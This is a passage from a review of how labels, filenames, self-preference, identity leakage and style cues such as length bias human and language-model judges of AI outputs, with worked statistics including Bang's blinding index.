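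The labels moved choices by up to 50 percentage points but scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness by at most 12. This fits the earlier finding that direct comparisons magnify small influences. The exact sizes are not very reliable, because the test used only ten titles and no margins of error were published. The names may also carry different reputations in newer models.

### Human and expert labels, and the reasons judges give

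*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested how labels naming the type of author affect a judge's choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence after the two texts described the source of each, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when the labels credited it to a human and the second to a language model, and 62% of the time when the labels were swapped. The difference was 16 percentage points for stories, compared with 4 for factual answers.

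An "expert" label influenced choices more than a "human" one. When the other answer was labeled as coming from "an unknown source", the human label shifted GPT-4o's choices on factual questions by 7 points and the expert label by 18. Answers credited to a language model also did slightly better than those credited to an unknown source. "Unknown" therefore works as an unfavorable label, so a blinded prompt should leave out the source instead of telling the judge that it is unknown.

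A larger study by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used six judges, all older than the current leading models. For stories, swapping the human and language-model labels shifted choices by 7 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 45 points (Gemma 3 27B). These are net figures, so verdicts that changed in opposite directions cancel out. Some of the smaller shifts on factual questions were a net change of only six or seven verdicts in 100.

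The judges also gave a short reason for each choice. In the 2025 experiments, no reason mentioned the label. In the 2026 study, source labels appeared in at most 2% of any judge's reasons on either dataset. The prompt for factual questions told judges to consider correctness and clarity, which may have discouraged them from mentioning anything else.

A judge that mentions a label hasn't necessarily relied on it. Marioriyad and colleagues labeled factual answers as written by Black or white authors. Qwen3-235B mentioned these labels in 46% of its explanations, but swapping them shifted its choices by only 3 points.

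### A name in a filename

Labels can also reach a judge by accident. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the deliverables' filenames, and a later experiment suggests this was sensible. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three judges to score the writing in four of his own texts from 0 to 10. Only the filename varied, from "Document.md" to versions such as "Document_from_Sergey.md" and "Document_from_Claude.md". Each judge scored every combination 152 times.

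Compared with neutral filenames and those naming Sergey, filenames that named a model lowered scores by an average of 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, but raised them by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Filenames had larger effects on individual texts than these small averages suggest, which matters when someone is having a single document judged. Sonnet scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher, and a book extract 0.56 points lower, when the filename named Claude than when it named one of Claude's rivals. Sonnet's average scores for a single text under different filenames differed by up to 0.85 points, which is 44% of the gap between its best-rated and worst-rated texts.

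The service Popov used to reach the models dropped the names of uploaded files, so he typed the filename into the prompt instead. In a small check with one text and Claude, naming Claude in the prompt raised the score by about 0.7 points, while naming it in an uploaded file lowered the score by about 0.3. These runs also used different software, but they show that a real attachment could have a quite different effect.

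Popov then repeated the experiment with 90 texts written by models from the same three families. All three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename named a model instead of a person. Judges scored their own texts higher when the filename named their own family instead of a rival, by about 0.02 points for Sol and Sonnet and 0.16 for Gemini.

Under the neutral filename, however, Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than its general strictness and the texts' quality would predict. Gemini scored its own 0.55 higher, while Sonnet scored its own 0.28 lower. Something in the texts affected all three judges' scores more than being told that the texts were their own.

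### Self-preference without names in medicine

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in every judge they tested, even with model names hidden. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered the same 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst. The answers appeared in random order, and the prompt told judges not to infer which model had written them.

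A judge that puts its own answer first may be right to do so. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the ranks that different judges gave to the same answer. They call the difference Answer Rank Bias:

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

Here *r*<sub>kqj</sub> is the rank that judge *k* gives to model *j*'s answer to question *q*, where 1 is best, and *J* is the number of judges. The first part is the average rank from the outside judges, and the second is the rank from the model that wrote the answer.

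Suppose the seven outside judges rank an answer 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8. The average rank is 35/7 = 5. If the author ranks it 2, the bias is 5 − 2 = +3 positions. If the author also ranks it 5, the bias is zero, whether the answer is good or bad.

On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions closer to the top than the outside judges did, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26. The bias was positive for all eight:

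| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Rival answers it ranked below its own | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
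| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

These figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 has a much smaller bias, but the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0, so Claude Opus 5 could move them up by only one position. The measure therefore can't be used to compare how strongly different judges favor themselves.

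The judges had also scored the answers on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. To check whether the criteria caused the bias, Ansari and colleagues removed them for 100 questions. The bias was about the same, at 1.26 positions. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller but still positive, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions depending on the length of the conversation.

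When the researchers revealed the models' names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, a change of −0.094 (−0.148 to −0.040). After correction for testing eight judges, only the fall for Claude Opus 5 was statistically significant, and Opus had almost no room to rise. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce self-preference here.

The different labels may explain why this seems to conflict with the effect of "your own selection". A judge shown the name "GPT-5.6 Terra" has to connect it with itself, and it may be unable to identify which model it is. The other models' names were also visible, so their reputations could have affected the ranking.

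### Why the two blinded experiments disagree

Chae and colleagues found no clear self-preference under blinding, while Ansari and colleagues found it in every judge. The most obvious difference is that the medical answers were written in the models' own words. A judge may favor familiar phrasing even if it doesn't recognize the text as its own.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how familiar answers were to judges from four older families of openly available models. Judges saw answers from other models in their own family and from the other three families, but never their own. They supported their own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more than judges from other families did. The wording of these answers was also more predictable to them, as they assigned each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability, on average, that other families'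 judges did. Controlling for predictability reduced the regression coefficient for family preference by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

This fits a preference for familiar style but doesn't prove one, because a text is also predictable when it makes the claims that the judge would have made. If a model believes that drug A is the best treatment, it will recommend drug A in its answer and probably rank other answers higher if they do the same.

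Shared belief could affect judgments less in the story experiment, which had no right answers. Judges could still have favored the kinds of constraints they tend to choose, but those choices were not very consistent. The published similarity scores imply that two selections by the same model shared only about 7 of their 20 constraints.

Real differences in quality may also contribute to the medical result. Answer Rank Bias removes the effect of quality that all judges recognize, but it can't be used to tell which judge is right when they disagree. If GPT-5.6 Sol includes a correct detail that the other judges wrongly reject, the high rank it gives its own answer is accurate but still counts as bias. Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed their physician review, which could help settle such cases.

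Differences in the judges' accuracy can also produce a positive bias. A strong model that writes the best answers and ranks accurately would put its own answer first, while less accurate judges would place it lower. A weak model that writes the worst answers and ranks almost at random would put its own answer near the middle on average, while better judges would place it near the bottom. Both models would have a positive Answer Rank Bias without favoring themselves.

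Random errors could explain part of the bias for Claude Opus 5, whose answers ranked highest, and for the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked lowest. They don't easily explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other judges put Sol's answers near the middle of the list, and random errors would have left them there instead of moving them close to the top.

The response format probably affects the size of the bias, since the medical judges couldn't rank two answers equally, while the story judges could give two selections the same score. The medical judges' scores were also less uniform than their ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 5-point scale than the outside judges did, even though it ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Terra may be a strict judge, which would lower its scores but not affect its ranks.

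### How much is uncertainty?

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested judges on tasks with known answers and found that stronger models favored themselves more, but often because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference, where a judge chose its own incorrect answer, was most persistent on questions where the judge had performed poorly.

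Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that these are also the questions on which a judge is least able to recognize a good answer. A student who can't solve a problem may also choose the wrong option when shown two solutions, whoever wrote them. To test this, they compared how often a judge chose its own inferior answer with how often it chose another model's inferior answer to the same question:

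$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own inferior answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's inferior answer})$$

On an instruction-following test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of beating a better answer. It gave other models' inferior answers about a 32.7% chance against the same better answers, a difference of 4.9 points. Most of what had looked like self-preference was a general failure to spot the worse answer.

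Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies. They conclude that uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in those experiments. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. One of the earlier studies had linked self-preference in news summaries to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from others'. With the control, GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

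The control may remove more than uncertainty. It subtracts every error the judge would make regardless of authorship, including confident mistakes that several models share. The researchers found that judges were about as uncertain about their own answers as about those of others, with a correlation of 0.85, but this doesn't rule out shared mistakes.

The average also combines very different results from different models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the excess among Qwen 2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. It was 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B. The estimates for the largest models come from only 50 to 60 questions each, but they suggest that more capable judges may retain more self-preference. The models in these tests are also much older than the medical judges, so there is little reason to assume that uncertainty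 accounts for 90% of the medical bias too.

### Can Answer Rank Bias separate recognition from shared belief?

Suppose a medical question has two defensible answers, drug A and drug B. One model recommends drug A and ranks its own answer first, while all the outside judges prefer drug B and rank the model's answer fourth, so the Answer Rank Bias is +3. The score would be the same whether the model recognized its own writing and favored it or preferred drug A without knowing who wrote the answer.

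Awuni and colleagues analyze a similar measure algebraically, and their reasoning carries over to ranks. Split the average rank that judge *k* gives to model *j*'s answers into three parts:

$$r_{kj} = m + b_j + g_{kj}$$

The constant *m* is the middle of the list, *b*<sub>j</sub> is the general standing of model *j*'s answers, and *g*<sub>kj</sub> is whatever is particular to this judge's view of this model's answers. If the *g* terms for each model's answers average zero across the judges, Answer Rank Bias becomes

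$$D_j = -\frac{J}{J-1}\,g_{jj}$$

The minus sign appears because a lower number is a better rank. The measure's main strength is that the general standing of the answers cancels out. Awuni and colleagues show that the alternative, comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, can mislead. By that comparison Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi looked neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. When they held the answers fixed and changed the judge, both showed the same bias of 7.6 percentage points.

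But the single term *g*<sub>jj</sub> combines every effect particular to the judge and its own answers, including recognition, familiar style, shared belief and any special ability to see that the answer is right. Answer Rank Bias alone therefore can't separate these effects.

Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't directly show how models rank their siblings' answers. But if models favored only their own answers, including the sibling's ranks would have roughly halved the effect, to about 0.6. If the average weights all the judges and answers equally, the two published figures imply that judges ranked their sibling's answers about 1.15 positions higher than judges from other families did,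 and their own about 1.4 positions higher. Most of the bias therefore doesn't seem to require a judge to recognize its own text, although the judge could be recognizing the family's style.

In one check, Roytburg and colleagues came closer to holding belief constant by using only other models' answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's own. The results agreed with their main analysis, though with more uncertainty. Belief in the conclusion therefore probably doesn't explain all of the self-preference that remained after their control, and style or recognition is a more plausible explanation for the rest.

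A more direct experiment would vary the conclusion and the wording separately. Researchers could write up both drug A and drug B in the judge's usual style and again in another model's style. If the judge favored drug A regardless of style, shared belief would be the better explanation. If it favored its own style regardless of drug, the cause would be familiarity or recognition. Asking the judge afterward to identify its own answers could help separate these two causes, since a bias based on recognition should be larger for the answers it identified as its own. Researchers have also tried to disguise authorship by rewriting the text, but this can remove familiar phrasing and clues to identity at the same time.

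The cause matters when the manager chooses a judge. If the AI system misread the exit clause when writing the briefing, it may misread the clause again when judging the briefing, even with the name removed and the text rewritten. A model from another family would avoid biases specific to the first system's family, but it could still misread the clause in the same way.

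## Whether blinded people can still tell the source

Removing the names from the two briefings protects the manager's ratings only if she can't tell who wrote each one. If the AI's briefing is four pages long and her colleague's is two, she may know which is which before reading either. Language-model judges may recognize their own writing in a similar way. Researchers can test for this identity leakage by asking evaluators to guess the source, but the guesses are harder to interpret than they seem.

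### What gives the source away

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment that had been sent to the advice service of a German university hospital. They deleted giveaway sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence", shuffled the two answers to each question and labeled them A and B. Two of the three evaluators still identified all 70 ChatGPT answers, and the third identified 69.

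Length was an obvious clue, since ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77. The middle half of ChatGPT's answers ran from 122 to 253 words and the middle half of the physicians' from 44 to 125, so picking the longer answer would probably have identified ChatGPT's for most questions. The evaluators were also co-authors of the paper and knew that every pair contained one answer from ChatGPT. Krichevsky and colleagues describe the study as blinded but concede that the evaluators were not blinded in practice.

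Evaluators may still be able to tell human replies from AI ones when the two are similar in length. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) asked 54 clinicians to rate replies to five invented messages from patients in online therapy. A human therapist and the model Llama 3.1 70B had each answered every message. The median length was 1,587 characters for the therapist's replies and 1,674 for the model's. The clinicians correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI ones. In their comments, they often cited informal or uneven writing as a sign of a human writer, and described the AI replies as polished but generic, and sometimes too empathetic.

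The substance of an answer can also reveal its source. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared answers to clinical questions from a model with access to medical guidelines and one without. The model with access cited sources in 89.3% of its answers, far more often than the model without, so the researchers deleted the citations from every answer. In 98.5% of 1,498 attempts, experts still guessed correctly whether an answer had used the guidelines. Some surface clues remained, but the researchers also suspect that the answers using the guidelines were recognizably more complete and better grounded. An editor can't remove that kind of clue without changing the quality that evaluators are supposed to judge.

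Leftover metadata is easier to deal with, though researchers can overlook it. Even after model names are removed, a neutral code can show which answers came from the same model. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, reviewers scored three models' answers to 40 questions about a childhood blood disorder. The answers were coded Q01_A to Q40_C, and each letter referred to the same model throughout. A reviewer who disliked the first few "B" answers could expect the next one to be poor without knowing that B was Gemini 3 Flash. The paper calls this "model-name blinding rather than complete style blinding". A separate random code for each answer would at least have removed the clue in the letter.

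### Bang's blinding index

The share of correct guesses can mislead when researchers report it for only one source. An evaluator who calls everything AI will correctly identify 100% of the AI outputs without recognizing anything. Clinical trials have the same problem when patients guess whether they received a drug or a placebo, and many trials use Bang's blinding index to deal with it. Researchers calculate the index separately for each group:

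$$\text{BI} = \frac{n_{\text{right}} - n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{right}} + n_{\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{don't know}}}$$

An index of 1 means every guess was right, 0 means right and wrong guesses were equally common, and −1 means every guess was wrong. "Don't know" answers pull the index toward zero. According to *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes*, Bang and colleagues put most weight on definite guesses because people may say "don't know" just to appear balanced.

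*Field Assessment of a Novel Household-Based Water Filtration Device*, a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo, shows why the index is needed for both groups. Most households thought they had a real filter, whichever kind they had received. Of the 99 households with a real filter, 97 guessed correctly and 2 incorrectly, for an index of (97 − 2)/99 = 0.96. Of the 93 with a placebo filter, 74 also believed theirs was real, and the index for that group was about −0.6. Without the placebo group's result, the 0.96 would look like a complete failure of blinding.

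The same calculation works for human and AI outputs. *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance* (Mehta, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) provides counts for both. Ten experts each graded answers to one medical school essay question, usually five by students and two by Bing Chat, a chatbot based on GPT-4. The experts learned only after grading that AI had written some of the essays. They then guessed the source of each essay and were right 36 times out of 68, or 53%.

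| Study | Outputs judged | Right | Wrong | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krichevsky and colleagues, three evaluators | ChatGPT answers | 69, 70, 70 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.97, 1.00, 1.00 |
| | Physicians' answers | Not reported | Not reported | Not available |
| Mehta and colleagues | AI essays | 9 | 11 | −0.10 |
| | Student essays | 27 | 21 | 0.13 |
| Lamm and colleagues | AI replies | 63% | 37% | 0.25 |
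| | Therapists' replies | 79% | 21% | 0.57 |

The missing row for the physicians' answers probably doesn't matter much. The evaluators saw the answers in pairs and knew that one was ChatGPT's, so they had no reason to call both AI.

Researchers have not agreed on the index value at which a blind has failed. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, treats values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic treatment, states that values up to 0.30 generally indicate success. The blind for Lamm and colleagues' AI replies, with an index of 0.25, would fail by the first standard but succeed by the second.

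It may be more useful to ask how much attribution bias the guesses could bring back. Let *a* be the share of AI outputs that evaluators believe to be AI, and *h* the share of human outputs that they believe to be AI. Suppose that believing an output to be AI costs it *b* points compared with believing it to be human. The AI outputs then lose *ab* points on average and the human outputs lose *hb*, so the comparison shifts against AI by

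$$b\,(a - h)$$

If nobody answers "don't know", Bang's index is 2*a* − 1 for the AI outputs and 1 − 2*h* for the human ones. Their average, *a* − *h*, is the fraction of the label effect that returns. For the therapy replies this is about 0.41, so if a manager like the one with the two briefings normally took 1 point off for AI authorship, these clues would bring back about 0.4 points of that penalty. For the medical essays the fraction is 0.01.

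This calculation assumes that a suspicion affects a rating as much as an explicit label does, and that evaluators already had the suspicion while rating. It also shows that a comparison can be fair even if evaluators have beliefs about the source. If they suspect human and AI outputs of being AI-generated equally often, their suspicions add noise to the ratings but don't favor either side on average.

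However, the average can hide large differences between evaluators. In Mehta and colleagues' study, one expert classified all seven essays correctly and another got all seven wrong, despite using AI detection tools. If all ten experts had guessed by flipping coins, two or more would have got every essay right or every essay wrong in only about one study in 70. Some of the experts, including the one who got every source wrong, probably saw real differences between the essays.

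### Recognizing a difference but naming the wrong source

The same thing may have happened in a study of treatment plans for body dysmorphic disorder, a condition in which people are preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, had GPT-5 and human specialists write lists of ten exercises in which a patient gradually faces feared situations. Three experienced clinicians rated the lists, believing that trainees had written them. The researchers then revealed that some came from AI and asked the clinicians to pick out the AI list in each of 18 pairs.

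The three clinicians correctly identified the AI list in 17 of 54 attempts (31.5%), where guessing would give about 50%. Their individual scores were 10, 6 and 1 out of 18. Labeling one list as AI meant labeling the other as human, so Bang's index is the same for both sources, at (17 − 37)/54 = −0.37.

A score of 1 is very hard to explain as guesswork, because someone flipping a coin would get at most one pair right less than once in 10,000 attempts. This clinician must have followed a rule that fairly consistently picked the wrong list. Jonathan and colleagues suggest that the clinicians expected AI to do worse, so they assumed the better list in a pair was the specialist's. A rater who makes this mistake while rating is still biased by attribution, but she marks down the human's work because she thinks it's AI.

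The layout of the test allows a simpler explanation. The AI list always appeared at the top of the screen, so a clinician who always named the bottom list would have scored 0 out of 18 without noticing any difference in the text. The two higher-scoring clinicians were right in 16 of 36 attempts, which is consistent with guessing. So although the below-chance overall accuracy needs an explanation, it doesn't establish that the clinicians could tell the lists apart. Randomizing the positions would have removed this doubt.

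In an earlier study of similar lists for obsessive-compulsive disorder, clinicians identified the versions GPT-4 wrote 67% to 94% of the time. The newer model may be harder to recognize, but the two studies also differed in the disorder and the raters.

### Did the orthodontists' blind hold?

Evaluators may still recognize particular models when all the outputs come from AI. Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, tested this after three orthodontists had scored answers by Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and Turkish. Each orthodontist looked again at 30 of the answers and guessed which of the three models wrote each one, or chose "unsure". The orthodontists named the right model 42%, 38% and 47% of the time. Ozcan and Allaf compared this with a chance level of 33% and concluded that the blinding had worked.

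The sample is too small to support that conclusion. If 47% means 14 correct answers out of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 64%. If all three orthodontists' answers are treated as 90 independent guesses, the average is 42%, with an interval of about 33% to 53%. The data are consistent with both random guessing and naming the right model about half the time. All three scores were above chance, so the best estimate is that some identity leakage occurred.

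The reported percentages are also hard to interpret. No whole number of correct answers out of 30 gives 42% or 38%, since 11, 12 and 13 correct would be 37%, 40% and 43%. The percentages may leave out "unsure" answers, in which case they are based on fewer than 30 guesses. If they count "unsure" as wrong, the chance level should be lower than 33%. For example, someone who answered "unsure" a third of the time and otherwise guessed at random would be right 22% of the time.

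Bang's index can't settle the question, because calculating it requires separate counts of wrong and "unsure" answers for each model. It would also need adjusting for three sources, because random guesses among three models are wrong twice as often as right, which gives an index of −0.33 instead of 0.

Blinding can also fail completely for one model even when overall accuracy in guessing the source is low. Gemini's English answers averaged 547 words, about twice as many as Claude's 265 or GPT-4o's 288, and made up 60 of the 312 answers in the study. Someone who recognized all 60 and answered "unsure" to the rest would have an accuracy of about 19%, which would make the blinding seem very successful. Reporting the guesses separately for each model and language would reveal the failure for Gemini in English.

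### People tend to credit a human with work they like

The clinicians in the body-dysmorphia study may have used quality as a clue to the source. Much larger datasets on art and poetry show the same pattern. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed an online test in which more than 11,000 readers of a blog judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made, then named their favorite. AI had made 26 of the pictures.

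People judged their own favorite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues estimated the difference at 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human-made each picture looked to everyone. The difference was almost the same for favorites made by AI (21.8 points) and by humans (22.4 points), so recognition of famous paintings doesn't explain it.

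The readers named their favorites after judging the sources, so they may have chosen from the pictures they already believed people had made. To check the opposite order, Chen and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Porter and Machery, in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote each. Five were by human poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and five were ChatGPT 3.5's imitations of other poets.

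The participants rated the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 for quality on average and the human poems 4.18. They attributed 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human poems to a human, so Bang's index is about −0.22 for the AI poems and 0.10 for the human poems. For the same reader and poem, each extra rating point went with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance of a "human" guess. This result fits Porter and Machery's proposal that readers treat their enjoyment of a poem as evidence that a person wrote it.

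Readers may also enjoy a poem more because they already suspect that a human wrote it. Two other groups in the experiment were told who had written the poems. Those who saw a poet's name rated the poems 0.81 points higher than those who were told that an AI program was the author. Among people who had to guess, poems they believed were written by humans scored 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were written by AI. The similar gaps are consistent with a suspicion affecting ratings about as much as a label does, but they would also arise if how much people liked a poem influenced their guess about its author.

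In the picture test, the difference was larger among people with the lowest opinion of AI art (24.8 points) than among those with the highest (16.6 points), which suggests that beliefs about the source somewhat influence enjoyment. Seeing intention or meaning in a work may also lead people both to like it more and to attribute it to a person. Some people may just want their answers to be consistent. Chen and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

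Guesses collected after a rating are difficult to use as a test of blinding because they can reflect which output the evaluator thought was better, not whether she recognized its source. Suppose an evaluator recognizes no sign of AI writing but assumes that a person wrote the better of two briefings. If the human version is better in 80% of pairs, she will guess correctly 80% of the time and Bang's index will be 0.6, even though the source had no effect on her ratings. If the AI version is better in 80% of pairs, the index will be −0.6.

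The pharmacotherapy result is open to the same objection. The three evaluators preferred the physicians' answer on 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 questions, so they could have made nearly all their correct guesses by attributing the better answer to the physician. This doesn't explain every correct guess, because one evaluator preferred ChatGPT's answer twice and still identified it as ChatGPT's both times. Given this and the difference in length, the blind very probably failed, but the near-perfect score doesn't show how much knowing the source affected the ratings.

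Asking evaluators to guess the source before they rate an output would make them think about authorship while they judge quality. Lamm and colleagues asked about the source on the same page as quality, so either answer could have influenced the other. A separate group could instead guess the sources of outputs that earlier evaluators rated equally good. The guessers could then rely less on quality as a clue, and their guesses couldn't affect the original ratings. This would measure whether the outputs reveal their source, but it wouldn't show what the original evaluators believed.

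### What clinical-trial standards ask for

A similar problem arises in drug trials. Patients who recover may conclude that they received the real drug, so a correct guess could be a sign that the drug works rather than that the blinding failed. In 2016, *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials* noted that researchers didn't have to report whether blinding had succeeded, and that there was no established way to ask the question or analyze the answers.

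The wording of the question can change the result considerably. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* compares two trials that its authors consider equally well blinded, although 60% of patients answered "I don't know" in one and 99% in the other. They generally recommend leaving out that option. Leaving it out would have made the orthodontists' guesses easier to interpret, but it would also have forced them to name a model when they had no idea.

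CONSORT is the main reporting standard for randomized trials. A 2006 review, *Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments*, criticized the version then in use for focusing on who was blinded instead of how. The review gives the example of a zinc treatment for colds, where blinding failed because zinc has a distinctive taste. The current guidance, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, asks researchers who claim blinding to explain how they did it and how similar the treatments were in features such as appearance, smell and taste. It mentions special flavors as a way to mask a distinctive taste.

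For an evaluation of AI outputs, the equivalent would be to report the length, layout and other visible features of each source's outputs, along with any steps taken to make them similar. Readers can check this information without relying on anyone's guesses. For example, the pharmacotherapy study's word counts alone would make a reader doubt the blind.

*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (2026), a checklist for studies that test language models on medical questions, recommends that researchers describe how they hid the source and verify that the blinding worked, for instance by asking evaluators whether they could identify the AI answers. But of the 142 healthcare evaluations reviewed in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, 80 didn't report whether evaluators were blinded. Another 41 reported that they were, and 20 that they were not.

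### Who can recognize AI outputs, and which model wrote them

On average, people are poor at recognizing AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to distinguish human from AI content. Seventeen studies concluded that people couldn't reliably do better than chance, and six concluded that they could. People did best with voices and worst with text. Of 24 results for text, only two had a confidence interval entirely above 50%.

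That last count understates what some individuals can do, because Ramos based the intervals on the number of raters and ignored how many texts each one judged. In one of the studies, two people rating applications to a physical therapy program identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. By Ramos's method, the interval for even two perfect raters would extend down to 34%, so their result would count as no better than chance.

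Even professionals can fail to identify the source. In another study in the review, 20 university language instructors had on average only a 28% chance of correctly identifying machine translations. Ramos also notes that evaluators of application essays and research manuscripts often judged AI-written documents to be both human and better, so the link between liking a work and guessing that a human made it may extend beyond art.

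Experience with AI tools seems to make people slightly better at identifying the source of pictures. In Chen and colleagues' data, people who regularly generated or critiqued AI images judged 64.9% of pictures correctly, compared with 58.1% for people with almost no experience of AI images. But a study of photorealistic images in Ramos's review found no significant effect of using AI tools. Neither result shows how well frequent users of AI writing tools can identify the source of text, which offers different clues.

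Expecting AI may help people recognize it more than general experience does. In one small study in the review, of 21 women, those who knew their conversation partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. This suggests an advantage of the approach used by Jonathan and Mehta and their colleagues, whose evaluators didn't know that AI was involved until they had finished rating. Even if they could recognize AI work when asked, they had little reason to look for it while judging quality.

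Some models are easier to recognize as AI than others. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* compared human readers with stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, on Japanese texts written by people and by seven language models. Readers judged Claude 3.5's texts to be AI-written 56.8% of the time, and GPT-4o's and Microsoft Copilot's less often. But they recognized human texts as human only 31.5% of the time, so a judgment of "AI" was weak evidence that a model had written the text.

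Differences in how often readers recognize each model's texts as AI-written could affect a comparison between models, even if readers can't tell which model wrote a text. If readers distrust AI writing and recognize it more often in Claude's texts than in Copilot's, they will take points off Claude more often. Overall accuracy close to 50% wouldn't rule this out, since readers could usually recognize one model's texts as AI-written and usually mistake the other's for a person's.

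Software can also detect patterns that people would probably miss. In Chae and colleagues' story-planning experiment, for example, a classifier often identified a model just from which sentences the model had chosen, so changing the wording would not have hidden the source.

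## How length, formatting and confident tone change ratings

When the source of the two briefings is hidden, the manager can still see that one is longer, has headings and has a confident tone. Any of these style cues can raise her rating. Some of the increase may be deserved, since a longer briefing can cover more and headings make a figure easier to find.

To separate a cue's effect from a real advantage, researchers can show an evaluator two versions with the same content, only one of which has the cue. An evaluator who judges substance alone should call this a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, summarized the answers of language-model judges with a simple score:

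$$b = P(\text{prefers the version with the cue}) - P(\text{prefers the version without it})$$

If a judge chooses the longer version in 60% of pairs and the shorter one in 20%, and declares a tie in the rest, *b* is 0.40. A score of zero means the judge has no overall preference, although it may have favored the longer version in some pairs and the shorter one in others.

### Length

A thorough answer usually needs more words than a superficial one, and an evaluator can see that a briefing is four pages long much faster than they can check what it says. Length is therefore a reasonable first guess at completeness, but it is misleading when the extra words add nothing.

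Soumik gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one version was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The table shows their scores next to results for the same five models from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a much larger study that measured the effect of length differently.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer (*b*), Soumik | Correlation between length and verdict, Norman and colleagues |
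|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

With 50 pairs, Llama's score means that it favored the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one. Claude favored the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, and GPT-4o only two, so neither result is strong evidence of a taste for brevity. (One of the paper's headline claims describes a preference for conciseness in all five judges, but the detailed results contradict it.)

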